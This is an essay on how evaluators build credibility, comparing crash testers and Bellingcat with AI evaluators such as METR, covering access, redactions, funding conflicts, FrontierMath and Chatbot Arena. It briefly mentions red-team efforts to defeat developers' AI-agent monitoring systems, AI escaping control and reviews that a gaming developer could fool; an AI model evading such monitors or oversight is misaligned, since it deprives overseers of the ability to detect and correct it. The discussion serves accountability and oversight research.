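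The laboratory Consumer Reports hired had simulated a much more violent crash than a 38 mph side impact. When one car hits another from the side at 38 mph, the struck car absorbs much of the momentum, and it and the child seat inside move off at about 19 mph (Fitzgerald, 2007, *Consumer Reports vows to do better*). The laboratory had tested the seats as if the struck car moved off at 38 mph, which corresponds to a collision at nearly 70 mph, according to Claims Journal's *Even Consumer Reports Fallible As Retraction on Car Seats Shows* (2007).

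The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency that regulates child seats, found the problem by repeating the test. It obtained 11 of the 12 models and crashed them under the conditions the magazine had described. "All 11 passed with flying colors," its head told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Evenflo, which made one of the seats, also ran 17 tests of its own within a week, according to CBS News.

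Consumer Reports (2007) said in its withdrawal statement of Thursday 18 January that it had received the agency's information on Tuesday night and Wednesday morning. The false result stood for two weeks, but the magazine withdrew it within about two days of hearing a specific reason to doubt it, before establishing what had gone wrong. It asked readers to suspend judgement on the individual seats and reminded them that any child seat is safer than none.

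The Auto Channel's *Consumer Reports Strengthens its Policies in the Wake of its Flawed Infant* (2007) reproduces the magazine's account of its response. The magazine wrote to nearly six million subscribers to apologise and suspended every rating in the article, including those from front-impact tests that the agency that exposed the error had not questioned. It also hired two outside experts to find the cause, a former head of vehicle safety research at the agency and a former head of a large crash-test programme for insurers. They had access to the project's documents and interviewed staff at the magazine, the laboratory and the agency.

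The experts blamed a misunderstanding between the magazine and the laboratory. The misunderstanding lasted throughout the testing because the magazine had designed the test with little advice from other specialists, partly due to its policy of keeping its distance from government and industry. This policy, meant to protect the magazine's independence, had made it less accurate. An AI evaluator that refused all contact with developers would risk a similar mistake, for example by running a model in a badly configured harness and reporting that it lacked an ability it had.

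Consumer Reports promised to consult outside experts on major new tests, to have a specialist review the work of outside laboratories where appropriate, and to look harder at any result that didn't fit real-world data. Its president would also have to approve any report that called a product "Not Acceptable" or questioned a whole group of products. But he told Fitzgerald that the magazine would still not show manufacturers its final test plans or its results in advance. This limit seems right. Manufacturers can help correct errors by advising on how to run a test, but seeing the results early would mainly give them time to argue.

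Consumer Reports had promised to repeat the side-impact tests soon, but by May it had decided to wait until experts agreed on how to do them. It introduced a new crash protocol in 2014 and says that an outside specialist in injury biomechanics reviewed it.

It is hard to tell how much trust the magazine lost because of the error. A study described by Knowledge at Wharton found that bids for the seats in online auctions moved with the mistaken ratings, so buyers believed them. The magazine remained a standard reference for shoppers, which may be due partly to how it handled the mistake and partly to its record over the decades before. The damage was also limited because the error was exposed quickly. Anyone could buy the seats, the magazine had stated the test speed, the result was startling, and a well-funded agency had a reason to check it.

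### Euro NCAP's first results

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, had no such history when it published its first results on 4 February 1997. Until then, European carmakers only had to pass a basic legal test. Nobody published the results, so buyers couldn't compare how safe different cars were.

Euro NCAP crashed seven popular small cars and rated each out of four stars for how well it protected the adults inside. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017), the Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three stars, four other cars got two, and the Rover 100 got one. The AA, a British motoring organisation, says Rover withdrew the car from sale a few months later.

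Carmakers attacked Euro NCAP's crash tests, claiming that a car would have to be built like a battering ram to pass and that no car could ever get four stars, according to the AA's *AA celebrates 20 years of Euro NCAP* (2017). Five months later the Volvo S40 got four, the only one of 13 family cars to do so in that round (Euro NCAP, 1997). Anyone could check that the carmakers' prediction was wrong, which probably did more for Euro NCAP's authority than any defence it could have published.

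The industry's attitude changed when Renault saw an advantage in the ratings. Max Mosley, the programme's first president, recalls in Euro NCAP's *Safety Does Sell* that he won over Louis Schweitzer, the head of Renault, who decided to design for the tests. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to get five stars, by then the maximum, and Mosley says its sales rose within weeks. Mosley was not a neutral source, but the European Commission also reports that carmakers that had been very hostile, including Renault, later advertised their stars.

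According to the same account, by 2000, three years after the first results, the Commission regarded Euro NCAP as the most important single mechanism for improving vehicle safety. Data from real accidents also supported the ratings. In collisions between cars, those with three or four stars were about 30% safer than those with two stars or no rating. Some of that gap might come from who buys which car, but almost no AI evaluator has real-world evidence like this.

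*Crashing Cars To Save Lives* (Ward, 2018) traces Euro NCAP's test method to years of publicly funded research at Britain's Transport Research Laboratory before the programme began. The old legal test crashed a car straight into a solid wall, which spread the force evenly across its front. Most real collisions are lopsided, so the researchers ran 32 experimental tests and settled on a barrier with a crushable face that covers only 40% of the car's front. In 1995, programmes in the United States and Australia were already using such a barrier at 64 km/h, the speed Euro NCAP chose.

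Ward also describes how carmakers persuaded the European Commission to propose a much easier legal test than the one based on the same research. In June 1996 the European Parliament voted unanimously to restore the researchers' version, which took effect in October 1998. Some of the improvement that people credit to Euro NCAP must therefore be due to the law. Ward credits the two together with saving an estimated 78,000 lives.

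According to Mosley, carmakers pay for most of Euro NCAP's tests, so Euro NCAP now has to protect its standing in a different way. Under its *Vehicle Selection, Specification, Testing and Retesting Protocol* (2025), whoever nominates a car pays for its assessment and normally chooses the laboratory, which looks uncomfortably like issuer-pays. But the same make can't go to one laboratory more than three times in a row, and Euro NCAP decides how to obtain the cars, which must be identical to those on sale and chosen at random. If a laboratory finds signs of a prototype part, Euro NCAP withholds the rating until it has repeated the test, and the manufacturer loses access to one of the more convenient selection methods for its next two models.

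A carmaker can't easily avoid a bad rating by not taking part. If it has put forward a new model that is still unrated six months after the first cars are registered, a member of Euro NCAP, such as a motoring club or a government, may pay for the test instead. Nobody can arrange such a test for an AI model that its developer keeps in-house.

### Bellingcat and evidence that anyone can open

Bellingcat began with far fewer resources than Euro NCAP. Eliot Higgins, a British blogger with no training in weapons or intelligence, had spent two years identifying munitions in online videos of the Syrian war. He launched the investigative site in July 2014 with money from small donors. That same week, a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board.

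Higgins and a group of mostly volunteer researchers collected photographs and videos that local people had posted of a Buk missile launcher on the road. They worked out where each picture was taken by matching buildings, road signs and trees to satellite images, and estimated the time from shadows and from when people mentioned seeing the launcher. They compared its markings, dents and other damage with those of a launcher filmed in a Russian military convoy in June. In November 2014 they published an article concluding that the launcher had come from Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. The article showed the pictures side by side so that readers could repeat the comparison.

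Newspapers and broadcasters soon cited the work, and the Russian government denied it. The official investigation, led by the Netherlands, had access to witnesses, intercepted calls and wreckage that Bellingcat lacked. It reached the same conclusion about the brigade in May 2018, three and a half years after Bellingcat, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence. Journalists and governments had begun to take Bellingcat's most important early finding seriously long before the investigation confirmed it.

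Most of Bellingcat's readers surely never checked a single photograph, but they could rely on hostile experts being free to do so, including those of a government that badly wanted to find a mistake. This openness also exposed Bellingcat to criticism. In 2015 it claimed, based partly on a technique that looks for uneven compression in a picture, that Russia had doctored satellite images of the crash area. Specialists in image forensics objected that the technique couldn't support the conclusion. Other researchers later used different software and also found signs of manipulation, but the criticism of the original method was still fair. Outsiders could make it within days because Bellingcat had published its working.

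Some of Bellingcat's later work is harder to repeat. When it identified the Russian officers suspected of poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018, it relied partly on leaked passport and travel records. Few readers could obtain these records or judge whether someone had altered them. By then, many people were willing to trust Bellingcat on such evidence because its open work had held up. An AI evaluator might build a reputation the same way, by first publishing findings that others can repeat and later publishing findings that depend on confidential access. The open findings would still be only limited evidence that the confidential ones were reliable.

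### What can replace a long history

Euro NCAP and Bellingcat both published their methods and produced findings that others could verify. Verifiable findings seem to matter more, because critics can use a published method only to decide where to look. Consumer Reports published the speed of its crash test, but the speed it gave was wrong. A second test exposed the error, and it required seats, a crash sled and someone willing to pay.

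Both bodies also began with results that displeased powerful people. Such results get attention and show that the source isn't simply working for those it judges, but by themselves they are weak evidence that it can be trusted. Euro NCAP gave up little by giving Rover a low rating, because it had no income from Rover to lose. In January 2007, Consumer Reports displeased nearly every maker of infant car seats with a result that was false. An AI evaluator that publishes an alarming report has shown independence from the developer, but it still has to show that the report is right.

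Powerful backers mattered for Euro NCAP but hardly at all for Bellingcat at the start. The British and Swedish governments, consumer organisations and the FIA, the international motoring federation, supported the crash tests. Euro NCAP quotes Mosley's estimate that the first substantial money, about £1 million, came from the FIA's motor-sport funds. Crashing new cars is much more expensive than looking at public photographs, which mostly takes time. Testing a frontier AI model for dangerous abilities is closer to crashing cars in cost, so an evaluator will probably need wealthy backers who don't build AI.

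A new organization can also make up for its lack of history by drawing on earlier work. Euro NCAP used a test that government researchers had developed over several years, and Higgins brought readers and experience from his earlier blog. A new AI evaluator can likewise adopt methods that other researchers have already criticized and corrected, although the field is young and has little settled work to draw on.

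Five famous cases can't show how often these approaches succeed. Euro NCAP and Bellingcat are well known because they became authoritative, and other testers must have published their methods, antagonized an industry and then disappeared. The cases do suggest that readers should consider who could prove a source wrong, and how soon, more than how old the source is.

### A car and a model

By that standard, AI evaluation is in a worse position than crash testing. If a car is already on sale, Euro NCAP generally buys it anonymously from a dealer, according to its *The Car Selection Explained*, and the manufacturer can't change the car after that. Most leading AI models run on the developer's own computers, so the developer can alter a model between tests, even after release.

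Cars are starting to have a similar problem, because so much of their safety now depends on software. Euro NCAP requires the latest software version for each test, has the laboratory check it, and publishes the version number with the rating. An AI evaluator could do the same, but its result might expire sooner than a crash rating, which stays informative for years because the cars people drive remain roughly the same as the one tested. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that a finding should apply only to the version and uses examined. An updated model would need a new assessment, and the finding would not carry over to a new group of users or a different workplace.

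Crash tests are also more standardized than AI evaluations. A crash at 64 km/h into a barrier of fixed design is the same test in every laboratory. Euro NCAP changes its requirements every three years, according to its *Car safety testing*, but everybody can see which requirements applied to which car. AI developers have reported scores on one well-known set of 500 coding problems after leaving out different problems, allowing different tools and averaging over different numbers of attempts. Readers then compared the scores as if they came from one test. An evaluator that ran every model in the same way would fix much of this, but it would not establish whether the problems measure anything that matters outside the test.

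Real-world evidence is the hardest part to replace. More than 45,000 people a year were dying on the European Union's roads in the mid-1990s, so researchers could soon check whether cars with more stars protected people better. There will be plenty of incidents to learn from for some AI risks, such as fraud or ordinary software errors, but hopefully none in which an AI system escapes its developer's control.

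The comparison is closer for models whose weights anyone can download. A second evaluator can run exactly the same model, just as NHTSA could buy the same car seats, and the developer cannot alter it or refuse access. Public demonstrations can be checked in much the same way if the model is still available, because a critic can try the same attack. An evaluator could use such cases to earn a reputation as quickly as Bellingcat did, but these cases mostly exclude the most capable models and the most sensitive questions.

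Euro NCAP's record also suggests that a rater has less influence when the people at risk aren't the ones buying the product. Its influence came from drivers who wanted to protect themselves and their families. Carmakers understood its ratings for pedestrian protection as well as the others, but those ratings worked much less well. A decade after the first tests, fewer than 7% of the cars tested had earned three of the four stars for pedestrian protection, and the European Commission expected real improvement only once new legislation came into force. Similarly, someone who pays for an AI model may care a great deal about mistakes it makes in their work, and much less about a small chance that it helps a stranger build a weapon. An evaluator could be right about that risk, and widely believed, without the developer losing many customers.

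## Who pays AI evaluators, what they may see and what they may publish

Euro NCAP can buy a car anonymously, but an AI evaluator needs a company's permission to study an unreleased model or how the company trains its models. The company can attach conditions to that access. Some of these conditions are now public, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies promised.

The biggest promises came in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to *embedded evaluation*, in which outsiders work inside a developer with nearly the same access as its staff. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), he said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should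 have "editorial independence".

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter of 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, proposes terms for evaluators' work inside AI companies. A developer, it says, shouldn't own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make its pay depend on the findings. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do similar work, and should be able to talk to staff one to one. They should publish their evidence as well as their findings, after a time-limited process in which the company may remove only certain kinds of sensitive material. Companies should also embed several evaluators, let them disagree in public, and protect them from retaliation, including loss of funding.

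Many of the signatories run or work for evaluators, so the letter is partly a list of what evaluators want for themselves, but the evidence from pollution auditors and rating agencies supports most of the list. The signatories also cite AEF-1, the forum's own standard, as an example of suitable terms, and name METR, SecureBio and the research group Transluce as early adopters.

### Money, tokens and a paying client

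METR takes no money from AI companies. Its funding comes from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it refuses gifts that employees of frontier developers make or direct. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. METR's website names donors including the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, but it doesn't list amounts, so readers can't tell whether METR could keep operating if it offended its largest donor and lost that funding.

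METR accepts what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of the developers' models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the main thing these companies sell, so an evaluator that takes millions of dollars' worth of them isn't financially independent. The objection is partly right, because METR uses some of the free tokens for general research and engineering, which is a subsidy. Free tokens for testing are easier to justify, since an evaluator has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd for a company to charge its own examiner for that.

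The theory of reputation suggests that it matters how much METR would lose if a developer cut off its tokens after a harsh report. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could probably buy much of what it needs. Readers could judge this for themselves if they had a yearly figure for the tokens METR gets from each company, valued at the price ordinary customers pay.

Anthropic pays another of its evaluators directly. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that Faculty, a specialist unit of the consulting firm Accenture, would try to break its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government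 funding would be better, and that neither exists yet.

Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which appears to break the forum's condition about other significant business. As a large customer, Accenture has a reason to want the product to be safe. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits when they think the models it recommends are safe. The contract is small beside Accenture's revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year, but Enron was a small client for Arthur Andersen too. Faculty's managers could come to care about Anthropic's fees as much as Andersen's Houston partners cared about Enron's.

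Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a pooled fund in November 2026. Under the earlier calculation about large clients, one client's share of an evaluator's income must be smaller than the chance that someone exposes a lenient report. An evaluator with a single paying developer can never meet that condition. If five developers pay equally into a voluntary pool and one leaves in anger, the evaluator loses a fifth of its income, so the chance of exposure must be above 20%. If the law obliged developers to contribute, none of them could withdraw their contribution.

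Paying evaluators from a pool does not determine who picks them. The researchers in Gujarat doubted that central payment would have worked if the plants had still chosen their auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators.

### Access and who grants it

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and mentions early talks with others, including the AI platform Hugging Face. The company says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture doesn't easily meet that standard if Anthropic pays for its evaluation work.

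Сизов (2026) gives more of the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian report on the announcement. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks and internal tools, roughly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams have. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment. As described, this arrangement comes close to what the forum's signatories asked for.

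Employees may be more cautious than their employer's policy suggests. OpenAI dismissed researchers accused of sharing information with METR, an accusation they denied. The dismissals may make staff at any developer more careful about what they tell outsiders. This matters because interviews with staff are one of the main advantages an embedded evaluator has over one who tests a model from outside.

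Two unnamed sources told Reuters that the developers feared embedded evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. But two of the remedies under discussion could do a lot of harm.

One was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. An engineer is unlikely to tell an evaluator that a safety test was badly done if a colleague from another department is in the room, and the forum's letter calls for candid one-on-one conversations.

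The other was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be a modest precaution if it applied to individuals, but if it applied to whole organisations, an evaluator's access would depend on one developer at a time, which is the large-client problem again. It would also prevent useful comparisons. In 2026 METR published the results of separate three-week attempts to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and found new weaknesses in both. An evaluator that sees only one company can't tell whether that company's weaknesses are unusual.

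Access also doesn't guarantee that the evaluator gets accurate or complete information. Someone who works with the company's tools relies on its logs and dashboards, and may not know what is missing from them. In 2025, after reviewing Anthropic's assessment of the risk of sabotage by its models, METR wrote that its own practices wouldn't be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said of METR's new access that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well.

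An evaluator also needs some freedom to choose what it studies. METR had more of this freedom when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research than it has when it reviews the company's risk reports, because tracking AI that improves itself was already one of the projects METR had raised money for. But Anthropic still had to agree to provide the data. A company can therefore influence what an evaluator studies by giving access readily on some subjects and slowly on others, and this would not show up as a redaction.

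OpenAI reached agreements with four outside assessors in November. Having several assessors meets one of the forum's conditions, and it could help expose a weak report, but only if at least two of them see the same evidence. If each examines a different risk, readers cannot check one assessor's opinion against another's.

### Who controls the text

A *redaction right* lets a developer remove material from an evaluator's report before publication. The most important detail for readers is whether the evaluator may tell them that material was removed.

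METR's 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 is a fairly harmless example of a developer removing material from an evaluation. When a reader asked what OpenAI had taken out, METR's Lucas Sato replied that it had removed details of a checklist of assurances, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that none of it had affected METR's conclusions. Readers have to take his word for that, but they at least know what kind of material is missing.

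By the autumn of 2026, evaluators were asking for more access and developers had more to keep secret. On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought "significant control" over what evaluators could publish, only weeks after promising them editorial freedom. Such a promise is hard to keep because, as another Reuters source explained, an evaluator may need information to judge a model's risk that the company regards as crucial intellectual property.

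METR published its own principles the next day, including a right to disclose whether a company had used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Anthropic announced its terms the day after that. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Anthropic may have asked for more earlier, but these terms are much better than the ones METR accepted from OpenAI in June, under which OpenAI had to approve the text of the report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

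The right to mention redactions is very useful even when the evidence stays secret. Suppose one in four of an evaluator's reports depends heavily on evidence that a developer removed. If the evaluator can't disclose this, readers must treat every report as having a one-in-four chance of being such a case. If it can and reliably does, they know which reports they can examine for themselves and which they have to take on trust. The right also gives the developer a reason to limit its redactions, because an evaluator that calls one unjustified will draw attention to it.

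Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that publishing conclusions without the evidence isn't good enough. She thinks words like "verifying" and "auditing" suggest a more mature science than exists. Companies don't make standard claims about the risk of losing control of AI that an outsider could check, and nobody has settled methods for measuring that risk. A financial auditor can give a one-page opinion because accountants broadly agree on what it means. An AI evaluator's opinion depends much more on judgement, and other researchers can't improve on that judgement if they can't see what it was based on.

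Anthropic says that some of what it knows would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that giving evaluators deep access is a way to be accountable without publishing it. If the details of faster training methods became public, every competitor could use them, including those that take fewer precautions. Cotra's argument is therefore stronger for interview findings about whether staff follow a safety rule, which would rarely help a rival, than for the results of training experiments, which might.

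### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tested this arrangement on a question where nearly all the good evidence was commercially sensitive. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's work on better AI.

METR's work on Anthropic lasted from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about half a year of one person's time. METR received no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal figures on headcount, the use of AI, the computing power used for different kinds of training, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as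 well as forecasts for a future model.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

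METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old rate, AI is adding about four-fifths of the old rate, but if the true figure is 1.3 times, AI is adding only about a quarter. AI's contribution, which is the more important question, would therefore be uncertain even if the 80% were right, and the 80% is itself in doubt.

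Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it aimed to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR disclosed this at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It added that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, and that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

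Readers can check the scores of released models, and they can question whether Anthropic's index weights its benchmarks sensibly or whether October 2025 is a fair place to put the break. But much of the case for a lasting acceleration depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's model Mythos, and otherwise no change in the pace.

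Readers have to trust METR about the unreleased models, and METR to some extent had to trust Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems. METR seems to have worked largely from scores that Anthropic's staff had produced. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 before METR arrived at 1.9. The two figures are close, but they come from the same index and overlapping data, so any fault in the scores would affect both.

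The forecast requires even more trust. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and that finding matters more for policy than the exact rate so far. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A critic who suspects that a shortage of computing power will limit the acceleration can't find out whether METR considered the point carefully, or at all.

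METR's access nevertheless revealed a discrepancy that nobody outside could have found. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate of a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement wasn't false, but it sounded much firmer than the private version.

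It is harder to say whether METR risked much by publishing this finding, and so whether it shows that METR will stand up to a developer. METR publicly corrected the impression that Anthropic had given. But Amodei had been warning since September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and the main conclusion supported him. Investors may also like to hear that a company is improving its product twice as fast as before. Anthropic probably lost little from the estimate itself and somewhat more from the comparison with its private report.

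METR doesn't seem to have simply found what it expected. Mowshowitz writes that the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a METR staff member, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This is some evidence against the worry that METR tells anxious readers what they already believe, though people who fear rapid AI progress may still have found the result easy to accept.

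A government institute or a second evaluator could read the unpublished evidence in confidence and say whether it supports METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's more forceful suggestion that Congress should subpoena Anthropic. Redactions could also expire. Details of how a company trained its models in 2026 will probably be much less useful to its rivals in 2028, and releasing them then would let other researchers assess METR's judgement. That would come too late for anyone deciding what to do now, but it would add to METR's track record.

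### Friends and former colleagues

Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic for any contract to make it independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts people from those companies. Accountants have to withdraw from an audit when they are too close to the people they are auditing, and Gyges suspects that similar rules would require METR to withdraw from examining Anthropic.

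The argument about money is less direct. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of nonprofit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former head, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the research centre from which METR split off in 2023. Gyges adds that METR more recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone knew where the money would end up, but admits there is no proof.

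METR's published policies address some of this. METR says that it avoids conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports, and that independent funding helps to keep its research accurate. Its ban on gifts from developers' employees is stricter than many nonprofits would think necessary. But its website's description of the ban doesn't mention outside investors in those companies, who have at least as much to gain from a favourable report. A link through two grant-makers is weak evidence that anyone influenced METR's findings, but better evidence that a small group of people has founded, funded and staffed much of this field. Evaluators and developers may therefore share assumptions that neither side notices.

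The strongest support for Gyges on personal ties is METR's statement, in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, that working relationships had affected some of its judgements. Few auditors would say this in print, and it makes METR's other disclosures more believable. It also means that personal ties can affect an evaluator's judgement as well as its appearance of independence. Someone who wants to keep working well with a developer's safety team can soften a sentence without deciding to, and conflict-of-interest rules on gifts and shareholdings don't cover that.

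METR also has an intellectual tie to the developers. In 2023 it helped devise the idea that companies should commit in advance to stronger safeguards as their models reach dangerous capabilities, and many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea. When METR reviews how a company applies such a policy, it may too readily assume that the policy is good. An evaluator from a different tradition, such as product safety or accountancy, might question the framework itself.

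Keeping a greater distance from developers would make it harder to find qualified evaluators, because the people best able to find flaws in a frontier developer's work have often worked at one or have friends who do. *Consumer Reports* tested car seats at the wrong speed partly because it kept away from industry and government specialists. METR could reduce the risk of bias while still hiring people from the field. It could keep staff with close friends at a company off that company's assessment, and have someone without such ties edit the conclusions.

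Gyges also argues that METR is too small. METR has told reporters that it has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. This is a good objection to the idea that six people could keep watch over everything Anthropic does, but a weaker one to a study of a single question. The New York Times's Blair investigation took ten people, and the San Antonio paper that caught him only had to recognise its own story. The acceleration study, with two and a half people, found a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report.

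The comparison with bank supervisors fails for a different reason. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave, but Anthropic can end METR's access when it likes, and no law obliges it to explain why. Gyges treats this difference as the least important, but it may matter most. The forum's signatories want protection against retaliation, including secure funding, and METR's donors already give it much of that. But donors can't replace a desk and laptop that Anthropic takes back, and METR's only remedy would be to tell the public that Anthropic had asked it to go.

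## How AI evaluators have handled their own mistakes

A developer's terms can also lead an evaluator into a mistake. In November 2024 Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch's contract barred it from disclosing this without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI gave permission only shortly before it announced its o3 model on 20 December. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored just over 25% on FrontierMath in OpenAI's demonstration, while models such as GPT-4 had scored less than 2%.

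### An undisclosed sponsor

On the day OpenAI announced o3, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking the company for its support. The line left out that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions. In January 2025, one of Epoch's contractors complained about the secrecy in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying, and one reader replied that some of them would have refused the work if they had known.

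Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied under the post that this had been a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published about two months after the benchmark, then gave the full terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and would get every solution except those to a set of 50. The contract had barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so Epoch was responsible for part of the secrecy.

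The apology also needed correcting. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch could verify scores independently using a set of solutions OpenAI hadn't seen. Epoch's lead mathematician then wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing that set and hadn't yet verified o3's 25% score, though he personally believed it. Readers had been trusting a safeguard that didn't exist yet. OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was also only verbal. The dispute produced no evidence that o3's score was false.

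Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish the same information without being asked. It seems to have kept the promise for FrontierMath, whose page now mentions OpenAI's funding and exclusive access and links to a conflict-of-interest statement.

A second fault in FrontierMath affected the scores directly. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version a month later. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, together 42% of the original 350. Some of these errors had probably been there since 2024. Scores rose, but the ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors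 in 42% of problems*. The errors therefore did not badly distort comparisons between models, but they had led people to underestimate how much mathematics AI could do.

Epoch handled this error much better than the first. It found the fault itself, warned people before it had a fix, counted the changes and kept the old version available. This error was also easier to admit, since a wrong answer in a mathematics problem is less embarrassing than a hidden sponsor. Keeping the problems secret may have made the errors last longer, because OpenAI was the only outsider with most of the solutions.

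### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

By 2025 journalists and developers commonly used Chatbot Arena, LMArena's ranking by user votes, to say which AI model was best. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million Arena comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that a few large developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. The Arena had also quietly stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, though its official list of retired models included only 47.

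Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average.

Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose own models were on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began asking questions in November 2024 because voters seemed to be seeing a Cohere model less often than its proprietary rivals. Cohere wasn't a neutral judge, but its grievance gave it a reason to investigate. The San Antonio newspaper that caught Jayson Blair was in a similar position.

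LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of the paper. It put the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain disappears as people vote on the released model. LMArena also said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. It pointed out that Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025. But according to Singh and colleagues, Cohere had done no private testing before they began it for their study, so the example doesn't show that smaller developers knew they could test privately.

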